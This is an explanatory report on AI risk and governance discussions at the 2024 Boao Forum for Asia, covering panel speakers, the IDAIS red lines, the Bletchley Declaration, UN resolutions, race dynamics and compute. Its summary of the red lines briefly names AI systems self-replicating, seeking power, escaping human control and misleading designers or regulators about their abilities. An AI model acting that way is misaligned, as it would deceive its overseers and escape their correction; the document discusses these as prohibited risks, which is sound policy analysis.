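# AI risk and governance at the Boao Forum for Asia Annual Conference 2024

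## What was the 2024 Boao conference, and where did AI governance stand at the time?

The Boao Forum for Asia is a non-governmental, non-profit organisation that brings politicians, business leaders and academics together once a year in Boao, a coastal town in China's island province of Hainan. Its 2024 conference ran from 26 to 29 March and included two panels on artificial intelligence. The panel on 27 March discussed AI-generated content (AIGC, the usual term in China for text, images and video produced by generative AI), and the panel on 28 March discussed how countries should govern AI together. Neither panel made any decisions, and they are of interest mainly because of who sat on them and when. A little over two weeks before the first panel, at least two of its speakers had signed a list of things that no AI system should ever do. The United Nations General Assembly had adopted its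 first resolution on regulating AI the week before the conference.

Former leaders Fidel Ramos of the Philippines, Bob Hawke of Australia and Morihiro Hosokawa of Japan proposed the forum in 1998. It formally opened in February 2001 and has held its annual conference at Boao since 2002, according to the Asian Development Bank's profile, *Boao Forum for Asia (BFA)*. *China's new forces bring opportunities to global development* (Cheng and Ma, 2024) lists 29 member states as its joint initiators. The forum was founded to promote economic cooperation in Asia and took up AI much later.

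In 2024 the forum's chairman was Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general, its vice chairman was Zhou Xiaochuan, and its secretary-general was Li Baodong, according to captions in a Caixin Global (2024) photo report. The description "non-governmental" needs some qualification, because Zhao Leji, who heads the standing committee of China's national legislature, gave the opening keynote and welcomed the guests on behalf of the Chinese government.

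The theme for the year was "Asia and the World: Common Challenges, Shared Responsibilities". About 2,000 delegates from more than 60 countries and regions attended, along with more than 1,100 journalists, according to Xinhua's *Boao Forum 2024 concludes on successful note* (2024). At the opening press conference, Li grouped the programme under five topics, including the world economy, science and technology innovation, and international cooperation (BRNN, 2024).

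Boao panels are discussions, and the closest they come to a result is a list of nonbinding "consensuses" that the secretary-general reads out at the closing press conference. In 2024, Li named seven and said there were too many others to list. According to the summary released by the Boao Forum for Asia (2024), the sixth was that innovation drives development but brings risks that call for precautions, above all with AI. Li did not specify which risks, or who should take the precautions.

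### The two AI panels

| Panel | Date | Moderator | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIGC Reshaping the World | 27 March 2024 | Unknown | Zhang Yaqin, dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research, Tsinghua University; Stuart Russell, professor of computer science, University of California, Berkeley; Liu Cong, vice president of the speech and AI company iFlytek; Frank Meng (Meng Pu), chairman of Qualcomm China; probably Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences |
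| Global AI Governance | 28 March 2024 | Tian Wei, host at the broadcaster CGTN | Mathias Cormann, secretary-general of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD); Dong Zhihua, counsellor at China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs; Kyoung Mu Lee, professor at Seoul National University; Lu Jinghui, chief security officer of the phone maker Vivo; Christopher Thomas, non-resident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution; Song Yonghua, rector of the University of Macau; Zhu Xufeng, dean of public policy and management, Tsinghua University |

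The governance line-up is firm, because CGTN's *Live* (2024) lists all seven speakers and the moderator. The list for the generative AI panel is drawn from news reports. Xinhua's *Experts at Boao forum express optimism about AI but urge oversight* (2024) includes remarks by Zhang, Russell, Liu and Meng but does not name a moderator. Zeng Yi is listed because Cheng's *Experts, execs stress responsible AI* (2024) quotes him alongside Russell and Liu at Boao on the same Wednesday, though it does not give the panel's title. NetEase's *AI applications, challenges highlighted at 2024 Boao Forum* (2024) also includes Kyoung Mu Lee and two executives of Youdao, NetEase's education company, but it does not make clear whether they sat on the panel, so they are not in the table.

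### Five months of declarations

Governments and scientists published an unusually large number of texts on AI risk between October 2023 and March 2024, in the months leading up to the Boao conference. Not all of these texts were about the same risk.

China's own statement came first, on 18 October 2023, when Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing summit on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The date comes from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, asked for the initiative to be circulated as a General Assembly document in his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*.

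Much of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, concerns relations between states. The ministry argues that every country, whatever its size or political system, should have the same right to build and use AI, and that developing countries should have a larger voice in governing it. It also says that those who supply AI to other countries should respect those countries' sovereignty and laws. China opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others' development of AI, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The ministry names no country here, but American export controls on advanced chips are the obvious target.

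The Global AI Governance Initiative covers safety more briefly. It proposes a testing and assessment system based on levels of risk, and "agile governance", which means using quick, adjustable measures such as guidelines while laws are being prepared. It calls on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable and to ensure that it always remains under human control. It also calls for prudence in military uses, above all from major countries, and for joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised crime. It states China's support for discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, but does not specify what that institution could inspect or forbid.

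Also in October 2023, scientists from China, North America and Europe met at Ditchley Park near Oxford for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that issue joint statements on AI risk. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, convened the meeting with Russell and Zhang Yaqin, who both later spoke at Boao. Their language was much stronger than the ministry's. In the statement, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) reproduces, the signatories warned that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They thought the risk could come from malicious people, who could easily get round developers' safety filters and might use the most capable models to help make weapons of mass destruction,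 or from future systems escaping human control.

The scientists wanted governments to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, monitor large data centres and make developers submit to independent audits. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They wanted registration to extend to copies and derivatives of open-source models, which anyone may download and modify. This is in some tension with Xi's initiative of the same month, in which China called for making AI technologies publicly available on open-source terms. A government could do both, but it would have to work out how to register copies that anyone can make.

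The day after the scientists published, the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, held on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed a declaration on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) traced the danger to intentional misuse and to unintended problems of control, where a system does not do what people meant it to do. The governments wrote that the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation, and they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

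China endorsed a text about catastrophic harm from AI two weeks after issuing one of its own that does not use the word "catastrophic". The commitments in the later text were light. Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to each develop their own risk-based policies, which might differ with "national circumstances". They said developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing, but set no threshold for when a model counts as dangerous and no penalty for releasing one.

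The scientists tried to supply part of what was missing. On 10 and 11 March 2024 the second IDAIS meeting took place in Beijing, with the Beijing Academy of AI as co-host. Its participants agreed on a set of red lines. A red line, in this usage, is something an AI system must never do, or that nobody may build it to do, whatever the benefit. The five in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) are:

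- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
- Power seeking: no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
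- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

Several of these prohibit an ability, whether or not the system uses it. Enforcing such a rule would require testing the model before an incident occurs. Words like "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" would also have to be defined before testing. The signatories recognized this and called for methods to make the lines measurable before there was a meaningful risk of crossing them. They put the burden of proof on developers. For enforcement, they proposed national registration of models and training runs above certain levels of capability or compute (the computing power used for training). They also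 wanted countries to lose access to global markets if an international audit found their rules below the common standard.

It is hard to judge how much official backing the red lines had. The scientists presented them on the second day to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' own account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The signatories included Zhang Peng of the start-up Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the consultancy Concordia AI, pointed out that their signatures did not commit either company to any concrete safety measure.

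The Boao speakers most publicly committed to red lines were on the generative AI panel rather than the governance panel. According to IDAIS's list of signatories, Zhang Yaqin, Russell and Zeng Yi signed both its first statement and the Beijing one. None of the seven speakers on the governance panel signed either. The closest link is Karine Perset, an official at Cormann's OECD, who signed the first.

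Two days after the Beijing meeting, on 13 March, the European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. According to the Parliament's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the law bans some uses outright, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. It also requires developers of the more powerful general-purpose models, those that could pose "systemic risks", to evaluate their models, reduce those risks and report incidents. The Act was not yet in force when the Boao panels met. The Council, which represents the member states, still had to endorse it, and most of the rules would not apply until two years after that process ended.

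China had no comparable law, but on 16 March a group of legal scholars led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published a draft national AI law, as AI Safety in China reported. The draft would require developers to register "critical AI systems" with the government and test them every year. These systems would include foundation models above an unspecified scale. Free, open-source models would be exempt. There was no timetable for a government version.

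The last and broadest of the texts was a resolution introduced by the United States, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March. The UN records it under *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The resolution is non-binding and had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that the Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, and to help developing countries close the digital divide.

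Reaching such wide agreement limited what the draft text, *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024), could include. It covers only non-military AI. The Assembly encouraged states to have systems tested before deployment and to let outsiders report flaws and misuse. Its list of AI risks names discrimination, damage to reliable information, loss of privacy, accidents and malicious actors, but not loss of human control, which the Bletchley governments had at least alluded to. AI Safety in China called the resolution the minimum on which all countries agreed, which seems right.

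Chinese officials drew on these documents selectively. Zhao (2024) devoted one sentence of a long keynote on 28 March, *Working Together to Meet Challenges and Create a Better Future*, to AI governance, promising to work with all parties to implement China's own initiative. Four days earlier, at the China Development Forum in Beijing, the vice minister who had represented China at Bletchley cited the initiative and the UN resolution but apparently not the Bletchley declaration. AI Safety in China took this as a possible sign that Beijing generally prefers UN-led forums.

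In February 2024, the American company OpenAI showed Sora, a model that turns written descriptions into video. Cheng's newspaper article interprets the Boao speakers' appeals for cooperation as an attempt to address the "AI anxiety" that followed in parts of the Chinese industry. China already had many models of its own. Cheng cites a Beijing city government report that counted 254 Chinese large models by October 2023. A large model is a neural network with at least a billion parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

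### What record of the panels exists

Most of the surviving record of the two panels is journalism, mostly from Chinese state media. Xinhua and China Daily, both state-run, reported on the generative AI panel. A Chinese-language Huanqiu article, *博鳌热词之“人工智能”* (2024), also covers Meng's part. The main report on the governance panel, *Cooperation urged for AI governance* (Xu, 2024), also in China Daily, quotes Cormann, Lee, Lu and Thomas but not Dong Zhihua, the one Chinese government official on the panel. *Experts discuss changes, risks brought by AI at Boao Forum for Asia*, from the business outlet Yicai, has a few more lines from Thomas, and the University of Macau (2024) published a summary of its rector's remarks.

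Searches found no programme, session summaries or transcripts published by the forum, though they may exist. The only text found from the forum itself is its closing statement, which lists seven consensuses. By contrast, the China Development Research Foundation, which organises the China Development Forum, published a written summary of a 24 March session there with Zhang Yaqin and the governance scholar Xue Lan, *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024). If a Boao speaker appears not to have mentioned a risk, a reporter may just have left the remark out. The best check would be CGTN's broadcast of the governance panel, which was scheduled for 22:30 Beijing time on 29 March.

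## What did the panel on generative AI say about risk and competition?

The panel met from 9:00 to 10:15 am on 27 March. According to the English version of the programme in Tropical Hainan's *Bo'ao Forum for Asia (BFA) Agenda Overview*, the organisers set it three questions: what breakthroughs to expect next from applications such as ChatGPT; how these had changed work and daily life "and what risks might arise"; and how governments and companies could work together on AI.

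Press reports of the discussion are also mostly about products, education, productivity and China's progress in building models. They report no speaker mentioning AI-designed weapons, cyberattacks or systems that copy themselves, even though Zhang Yaqin, Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi had all signed red lines on those dangers about two weeks earlier. Xinhua mentions a fear that AI could threaten human beings, but in its reporter's own words. In these reports, Russell and Zeng came closest to discussing such dangers. Russell said that living safely with very capable AI is an unsolved problem, and Zeng said that protecting humanity from AI's risks would take a worldwide effort.

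### Who was on the panel?

Zeng was almost certainly on the panel with Russell. Lim (2024), in *US-China competition overshadows Boao forum on economic cooperation*, describes a session on AI-generated content where Russell answered a question about rivalry with the United States. Lim then quotes Zeng on the same subject, speaking to "a packed hall", before turning to "another panel" on electric vehicles. Lim doesn't explicitly say that Zeng and Russell shared a stage, but the passage is hard to read any other way.

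The evidence that the two Youdao executives, chief executive Zhou Feng and senior vice president Liu Renlei, spoke on this panel is much weaker. In the remarks NetEase reports, both talked about their own business. Zhou discussed putting large models into more of Youdao's products, and Liu Renlei discussed AI for personalised teaching. They may well have spoken elsewhere at the forum, whose programme included an invitation-only roundtable for private entrepreneurs that same afternoon.

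It is unclear whether Kyoung Mu Lee of Seoul National University made his remark on this panel or on the governance panel the next day. NetEase quotes him right after introducing this panel, but he also spoke on the governance panel.

### What did the speakers expect of the technology?

Russell was impressed by large language models, which he compared to a first taste of having intelligence on tap, like electricity. He also thought they had very significant gaps, and said that closing those gaps would take international collaboration in research and regulation.

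According to NetEase, he described the next milestone as showing that people can build AI systems that learn and generalise much as humans do, with internal workings that people can understand. Generalising means applying what has been learned to situations unlike the training examples. Understanding the internal workings matters for safety because developers who cannot see how a model reaches its answers must rely on testing its behaviour, and no set of tests covers every situation that might arise later.

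Russell said businesses would need good data and well-structured processes to use AI, and that the systems would have to be reliable and accurate. He thought existing technology could do a lot for education within the decade, including giving every child on earth high-quality individual teaching.

Lee went further and said it was "almost time to enter the era of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. He expected it to be used in machines such as vehicles and robots.

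Zhang was optimistic on more general grounds. He said that people have the wisdom to guide technologies as well as to invent them. He acknowledged that there were already risks, and wanted governance in place while the industry was still developing. Xinhua reports little else of his views on the subject, though he had made much more detailed proposals in Beijing three days earlier.

I-AIIG (2026), Tsinghua University's institute for international AI governance, reports that Zeng and three other experts spoke about the dangers of advanced AI at a public meeting in Washington on 30 April 2026. According to the institute, they thought governance responses so far were insufficient and current assessments might underestimate the risk of AI becoming uncontrollable.

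### What did the industry speakers want?

Liu Cong of iFlytek talked mostly about applications and about who controls the technology behind them. The title of iFLYTEK's own account, *Boao Forum for Asia 2024 Annual Conference* (2024), includes his call for an "independent and controllable" large model. This meant training on a computing platform that iFlytek had launched with the Chinese company Huawei. iFlytek had used the platform for Spark 3.5, released in January, and planned to release Spark 4.0 in June.

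Cheng reported that Liu expected Spark to match GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in Chinese by mid-2024. Global Times' *AI remains key engine for boosting China's development* (2024) reports that experts and industry figures at Boao that day thought some Chinese models were already comparable to GPT-4 in some ways. Liu said China needed to understand clearly where it still lagged.

He represented one of many companies in the field. Cheng's count of 254 Chinese large models confusingly defines each as having "a parameter of at least a billion tokens". Tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from. The threshold should be a billion parameters, the unit Cheng (2023), in *China making headway in large-scale AI models*, used for an earlier count of 79.

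Liu described uses including learning devices for children, assistants for teachers and an app that answers questions about medicines. iFlytek also said its coding tool had made its own code design 50% more efficient, but did not explain how it measured this. Liu said general AI might create social risks and ethical challenges, and that developers would need to apply limits and controls throughout. He wanted governments to start research and legislation early. The only specific effect on society in iFlytek's account is the change in employment, on which he advised people to embrace AI.

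Frank Meng of Qualcomm China, whose parent company designs chips for phones, thought the discussion was too focused on giant models in data centres. Smaller models that write text or generate images and music were just as important, he said, according to Huanqiu. He expected generative AI to run partly in the cloud and partly on people's devices, which would help protect their privacy. He also pointed to generative AI's high energy use and rising network costs. His arguments are reasonable, and they also favour the kind of chip Qualcomm sells.

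Meng also called for global cooperation on governance and standards. He largely meant standards for making AI systems work together and spreading their use, rather than standards for what a system must never do.

In an interview with reporters, separate from the panel, Meng said he was not anxious about AI replacing humans altogether. He was more worried that people who had mastered AI would use that advantage to exploit everyone else. His remedy was to spread the technology quickly, especially in education. His worry is a good reason to doubt what Russell said about competition.

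### Is there any need to race for AI?

OpenAI's release of Sora the month before had set off another round of debate in China about whether the country was falling behind. Asked about this on the panel, Russell said competition in AI was healthy, but that it was "a huge mistake" to think of it as a zero-sum game, where whatever one side gains the other must lose. Put together from Lim's and Cheng's reports, his argument goes like this:

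1. Suppose people manage to build AI that is safe, beneficial and more capable than human beings.
2. That AI could be a source of "unlimited wealth".
3. One country's having it would not leave less for others, because people can always make more copies.
4. So there is no point in competing over it. Russell compared this to arguing over "who has more copies of a digital newspaper".

He added that the more important issue was how to live safely with such technology, which was still an open question.

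Zeng also rejected the idea of a contest between the United States and China. He said neither would lead AI's development alone, and many countries could find opportunities in infrastructure and applications. He thought different cultures could contribute different ideas of what the technology is for, but the whole world had to deal with its risks together. China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024) reports that he made a similar point in Beijing that September, saying that countries work on AI safety because each faces risks it cannot fully anticipate, not to compete for international influence.

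Russell's argument is weakest where it moves from "people can make more copies" to "there is no point in competing". People can share a newspaper only if they can get a copy, and whoever builds the first very capable AI could keep it secret. Running it also takes chips and electricity, which, unlike software, are scarce. Liu's plan for a model that China controls makes most sense if Chinese companies cannot count on others to share models or chips.

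Unlike wealth, which everyone can gain at once, a military advantage is always an advantage over someone else. Meng's worry therefore also applies on a larger scale. If the first country to build such AI could dominate the others, or the first company could shut out its competitors, coming second might be very bad even if the AI was safe.

Racing could also make the AI less safe, if developers skip tests to finish first. To see how these considerations interact, suppose two countries are trying to build very capable AI. If both are careful, there is a 90% chance that the result is safe. If one or both race, the chance falls to 60%. A country that races alone finishes first; otherwise, each is equally likely to finish first. Safe AI is worth 100 to the country that builds it first. These numbers are only illustrative. The table gives the average result for one country under three assumptions.

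| Assumption | Both are careful | It races, the other is careful | It is careful, the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second place is worth 80; unsafe AI is worth 0 to both | 81 | 60 | 48 | 54 |
| Second place is worth 0; unsafe AI is worth 0 to both | 45 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Second place is worth 0; unsafe AI costs both 100 | 35 | 20 | −40 | −10 |

The first row is close to Russell's picture. Coming second is nearly as good as coming first, so a country that abandons caution while the other stays careful only hurts itself, going from 81 to 60. In the second row, the winner takes everything, so a country that makes the same decision gains, going from 45 to 60. The other country has the same incentive, so both race and end up with 30. Both would do better if they both stayed careful, but neither can fix this by holding back alone.

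A common reply is that nobody wins a race to unsafe AI. The third row shows why this reply should be taken seriously. Second place is still worth nothing, but an unsafe AI now harms the country that built it as well as its rival. A country that starts racing while the other is careful drops from 35 to 20, so it is no longer tempted to race.

At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Russell, Zhang and other scientists warned that misuse or loss of control of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024). They added that nobody had yet developed the science needed to control advanced AI. According to I-AIIG, Zeng and the three other experts at the Washington meeting chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 also argued that uncontrollable AI was a plausible outcome if nobody dealt with the risk, and compared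 the cooperation they wanted to nuclear arms control during the Cold War.

How well the reply works depends on how likely governments think a disaster is. A government that puts the risk at 1% and expects to dominate the world if it wins may still decide to race. Even in the third row, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, scoring −10 instead of −40. Being careful is worthwhile only if each side has good reason to believe the other is being careful too, which is why arms control treaties usually come with inspections. At Boao, Russell called for international collaboration on regulation, but the press reports of the panel contain no proposal for how one country could check on another.

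## What did the governance panel say about rules and international cooperation?

The panel on 28 March dealt directly with international rules. According to press reports, the speakers wanted governments to talk to each other more and the benefits of AI to reach more countries. Mathias Cormann mentioned an update of the OECD's AI principles, and Dong Zhihua mentioned a resolution that China planned to bring to the UN. Governments had adopted both texts by the end of July 2024, and neither is binding. No speaker is on record explaining how countries could stop someone from building a dangerous system.

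### What did the speakers propose?

According to the full text of Xu's article, Dong, the foreign ministry counsellor, said that international mechanisms should give all countries equal rights and opportunities in AI, under equal rules, and that the UN should play the central role. She said China would submit a draft resolution on helping developing countries build and govern AI. She also opposed the "small yard, high fence" approach, a phrase American officials have used for strict controls on a narrow set of technologies, such as advanced chips.

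Dong's objections to exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" repeat China's Global AI Governance Initiative almost word for word, although Xu does not report her naming it. Her quoted remarks do not include the initiative's points on testing AI systems and keeping them under human control. Neither Xu nor Yicai mentions the Bletchley summit, nor does NetEase's report on the previous day's panel.

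The UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution by consensus in July 2024. The resolution had 143 co-sponsors, 20 more than the American resolution in March, according to a 2024 statement by China's delegation to the OPCW, the international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons (*中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题“新兴技术”下的发言*). That autumn, China and Zambia held a meeting at the UN, where China promised ten actions in areas including infrastructure, training and safety governance.

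Cormann said that policymakers and experts needed to talk both within and between countries. He told the panel that the OECD was updating its 2019 AI principles. Ministers adopted the update on 3 May 2024. Under the revised principles, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. This is closer to the scientists' worries about losing control than anything reported from the panel, but the OECD left each government to decide how to apply it. China is not a member of the OECD, which is made up mostly of rich democracies, but through the G20 it had endorsed principles drawn from the 2019 version.

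Cormann also expected AI to disrupt the labour market very significantly. He said governments still needed policies to deal with the disruption and make sure people were not left behind.

Kyoung Mu Lee wanted rules for users as well as for companies that develop and sell AI, because users may use it maliciously. This is sensible, but such rules work best on people the authorities can identify. Someone who downloads an open-source model and runs it at home is hard to monitor, so developers still bear much of the responsibility for the most dangerous abilities.

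Lu Jinghui of the phone maker Vivo said his company used AI to improve its products and used governance to keep innovations in its customers' interests. Song Yonghua of the University of Macau wanted more AI education for students and the general public, especially in ethics and law. Searches in English and Chinese found no report of what Zhu Xufeng of Tsinghua said.

### Should every country have its own compute?

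Christopher Thomas of the Brookings Institution made the proposal that matters most for safety, which was to find a way for every country to build its own computing clusters. Yicai reports that he thought this would take massive investment. He said computing is so expensive that only a small group controls it, which concentrates power in the AI industry. Yicai also cites an estimate by the research firm PitchBook that deals by Microsoft, Google and Amazon made up two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023.

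A computing cluster large enough to train the best models can also be used to train dangerous ones. Earlier that month, scientists in Beijing had asked governments to register large training runs. Registration is easier when only a few places can carry out such runs.

The case for spreading compute is still strong. A country without its own compute depends on foreign suppliers, who can raise their prices or cut it off. It will struggle to adapt models to its own languages or to check a foreign developer's safety claims, since testing a large model also takes compute. It also has little reason to obey rules written by the countries that own the chips. And if a handful of companies or governments controlled all the very capable AI, they would have enormous power over everyone else, even if the AI did exactly what they wanted.

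The case for limits starts from the number of developers. If each developer of very capable AI independently had a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year would be about 10% with five developers and 64% with fifty. The 2% is invented, and five developers racing each other might well be more reckless than fifty who aren't racing. But if one accident could do irreversible harm, adding developers is dangerous unless each becomes much safer.

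Compute is also easier to control than data and algorithms, which people can copy at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, and big data centres are hard to hide. In May 2024, Zhang Yaqin and 24 others warned in *Science* that more autonomous AI could bring large-scale social harm and malicious use (Tsinghua University, *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章*, 2024).

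The size of the clusters determines how far the two aims conflict. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A leading AI chip of 2024 could do very roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. Reaching the threshold would take about 290,000 chip-days, or 3,200 chips running for three months. A country with 300 of these chips would need more than two and a half years, but it could use them for research, or to run and adapt existing models for its schools and hospitals.

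Governments could help each other build modest clusters while requiring anyone who trains a model above the threshold to register and accept tests. Under nuclear treaties, countries similarly accept inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power.

There are two problems with this. First, developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. Beijing Review's *Boao Forum discusses how countries and enterprises should approach AI* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, rivalled leading American chatbots on several benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Second, running a model takes far less compute than training it, so once a developer publishes a dangerous model, even a small cluster may be enough to misuse it.

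Dong's complaint about the "high fence" is strongest against export controls, which restrict buyers by country regardless of how they plan to use the chips. It is much weaker against a registration rule that applies to American and Chinese developers alike. Chinese legal scholars had proposed such a rule twelve days before the panel. According to AI Safety in China, their draft law would let the government define the models it covers by compute, number of parameters or extent of use.

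### What was China's official position that week?

Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister of science and technology who had represented China at Bletchley, gave the fullest official statement at the China Development Forum on 24 March. The China Development Research Foundation's Chinese-language summary of his speech is mostly about growth. He wanted China to produce original breakthroughs, explore several routes to artificial general intelligence and spread AI through industry.

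He was more specific about risk than Dong was in her reported remarks. He said that generative models can cheaply produce false accounts of people and events, which could weaken public trust in true information. He also mentioned privacy leaks and users becoming emotionally dependent on AI products. He said AI might come to exceed human intelligence in some fields and threaten humanity's common interests. He proposed keeping AI under human control at all times, with stronger data protection and ethical rules for research. He did not say what would count as losing control or who would check.

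On international governance, Wu mentioned China's work with UN bodies and said it had helped bring about the General Assembly's resolution of 21 March. In both the summary and Concordia AI's account, he cites China's own initiative but not the Bletchley Declaration.

Concordia AI plausibly reads this as a sign that China may prefer forums led by the UN. Dong said much the same about the UN four days later, and Britain had chosen whom to invite to Bletchley, whereas every member state has a vote in the General Assembly. But this reading relies heavily on one omission from a summary, which does not mean that China had withdrawn its support for the declaration. Foreign minister Wang Yi had told reporters on 7 March that development and security deserved equal emphasis, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance* (2024). Wu also called for multi-level regional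 and global platforms for governing AI, which leaves room for organisations outside the UN.

### What did later Boao conferences say about AI governance?

Speakers talked about AI's dangers more openly at the 2025 conference, held from 25 to 28 March, than they had in 2024. Beijing Review described a "major change in tone", from celebrating AI's opportunities to addressing its risks. Huanqiu reports that Zhang Yaqin, on a panel about balancing the use of AI with its governance, said AI agents should not be able to copy themselves. No report says he made this point at Boao in 2024.

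In interviews at the forum, Zeng Yi argued that countries do not have to choose between safety and progress. He said new research had found that making large models safer had an almost negligible effect on their ability to solve problems. If this holds widely, developers lose one common excuse for neglecting safety. But much of the burden of safety comes from other things, such as delaying a release until testers have finished. Some red lines also forbid an ability outright, such as a system's ability to improve itself, so developers must give it up even if they can make an ordinary chatbot safer with almost no loss of performance.

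Other speakers were dissatisfied with what governments had done so far. Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of China's State Council, said that many principles had not been put into practice since researchers and industry figures agreed on the voluntary Asilomar principles in 2017. Guy Ryder, a UN under-secretary-general, complained that international dialogue on AI involved only a few countries. Youngsuk Chi of the information company RELX said there was no globally accepted mechanism to control how far AI develops.

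Satisfying both Ryder and Chi would be hard. The General Assembly had brought in every country in March 2024 by leaving out military AI and any mention of losing control of AI. But a mechanism strict enough to stop a developer would probably have to start with the few countries where the largest models are built.

The 2026 conference ran from 24 to 27 March, and CGTN (2026) expected restoring confidence in multilateralism to be a central subject. The AI coverage focused more on business. Li (2026) reported that industry leaders at a roundtable on 26 March urged companies and individuals to embrace the technology. According to China Daily (2026), the forum's annual economic report described the centre of AI development as gradually moving from Europe and the United States to Asia. A search found no report of a panel on AI governance that year, though there may have been one among the nearly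 50 events.

### Where do China's proposals for international bodies stand?

China has supported new UN bodies and founded an organisation of its own. In 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for talks among governments, and an independent scientific panel on AI. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, given at the launch of the dialogue on 25 September, China's deputy foreign minister called the creation of both bodies a significant step forward (Ma, 2025). The dialogue partly addresses Ryder's complaint.

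Two months before that launch, China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos among them, and Caixin Global (2026) adds Brazil and Ethiopia. Neither list includes the United States. Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

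WAICO complicates Concordia AI's reading. It is outside the UN system, although its members commit to the purposes of the UN Charter and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. China may be less attached to the UN itself than to forums where developing countries have a large voice and the United States cannot set the terms. But adding forums risks further fragmentation. *The United Nations as the “Main Channel” for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a paper published by Fudan University, describes AI governance as increasingly fragmented.

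WAICO was still being set up in November 2026. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said the organisation had 38 founding members and that China would work to get it running, Xinhua reports. He said it would focus on practical cooperation and on building capacity in developing countries.

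In one small example of such work, China and the OPCW held a course in Shanghai in June 2025, attended by 39 people from 28 countries, according to the Chinese delegation's *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*. Courses like this can help governments understand AI well enough to regulate it. Stopping a developer from crossing a red line would take other powers, such as the power to inspect data centres or test models. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions no such powers, only the aim of making AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

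## What did Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan propose that month, and where?

Zhang Yaqin made his detailed proposals in Beijing on 24 March 2024, three days before he spoke at Boao. He was on a China Development Forum panel with Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University. Zhang proposed labels on AI-generated characters, a legally responsible person or company behind every robot, stricter rules for riskier models, more money for risk research, and red lines. Xue mostly explained why AI is hard to govern. Of Zhang's five proposals, labelling has got furthest in Chinese law.

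Searches in English and Chinese found no report of Xue at Boao that year. AI Safety in China lists his notable remarks from those weeks as a magazine interview, a roundtable and the Beijing forum. The Tsinghua dean on CGTN's list for the Boao governance panel is Zhu Xufeng. Xue may still have attended without speaking.

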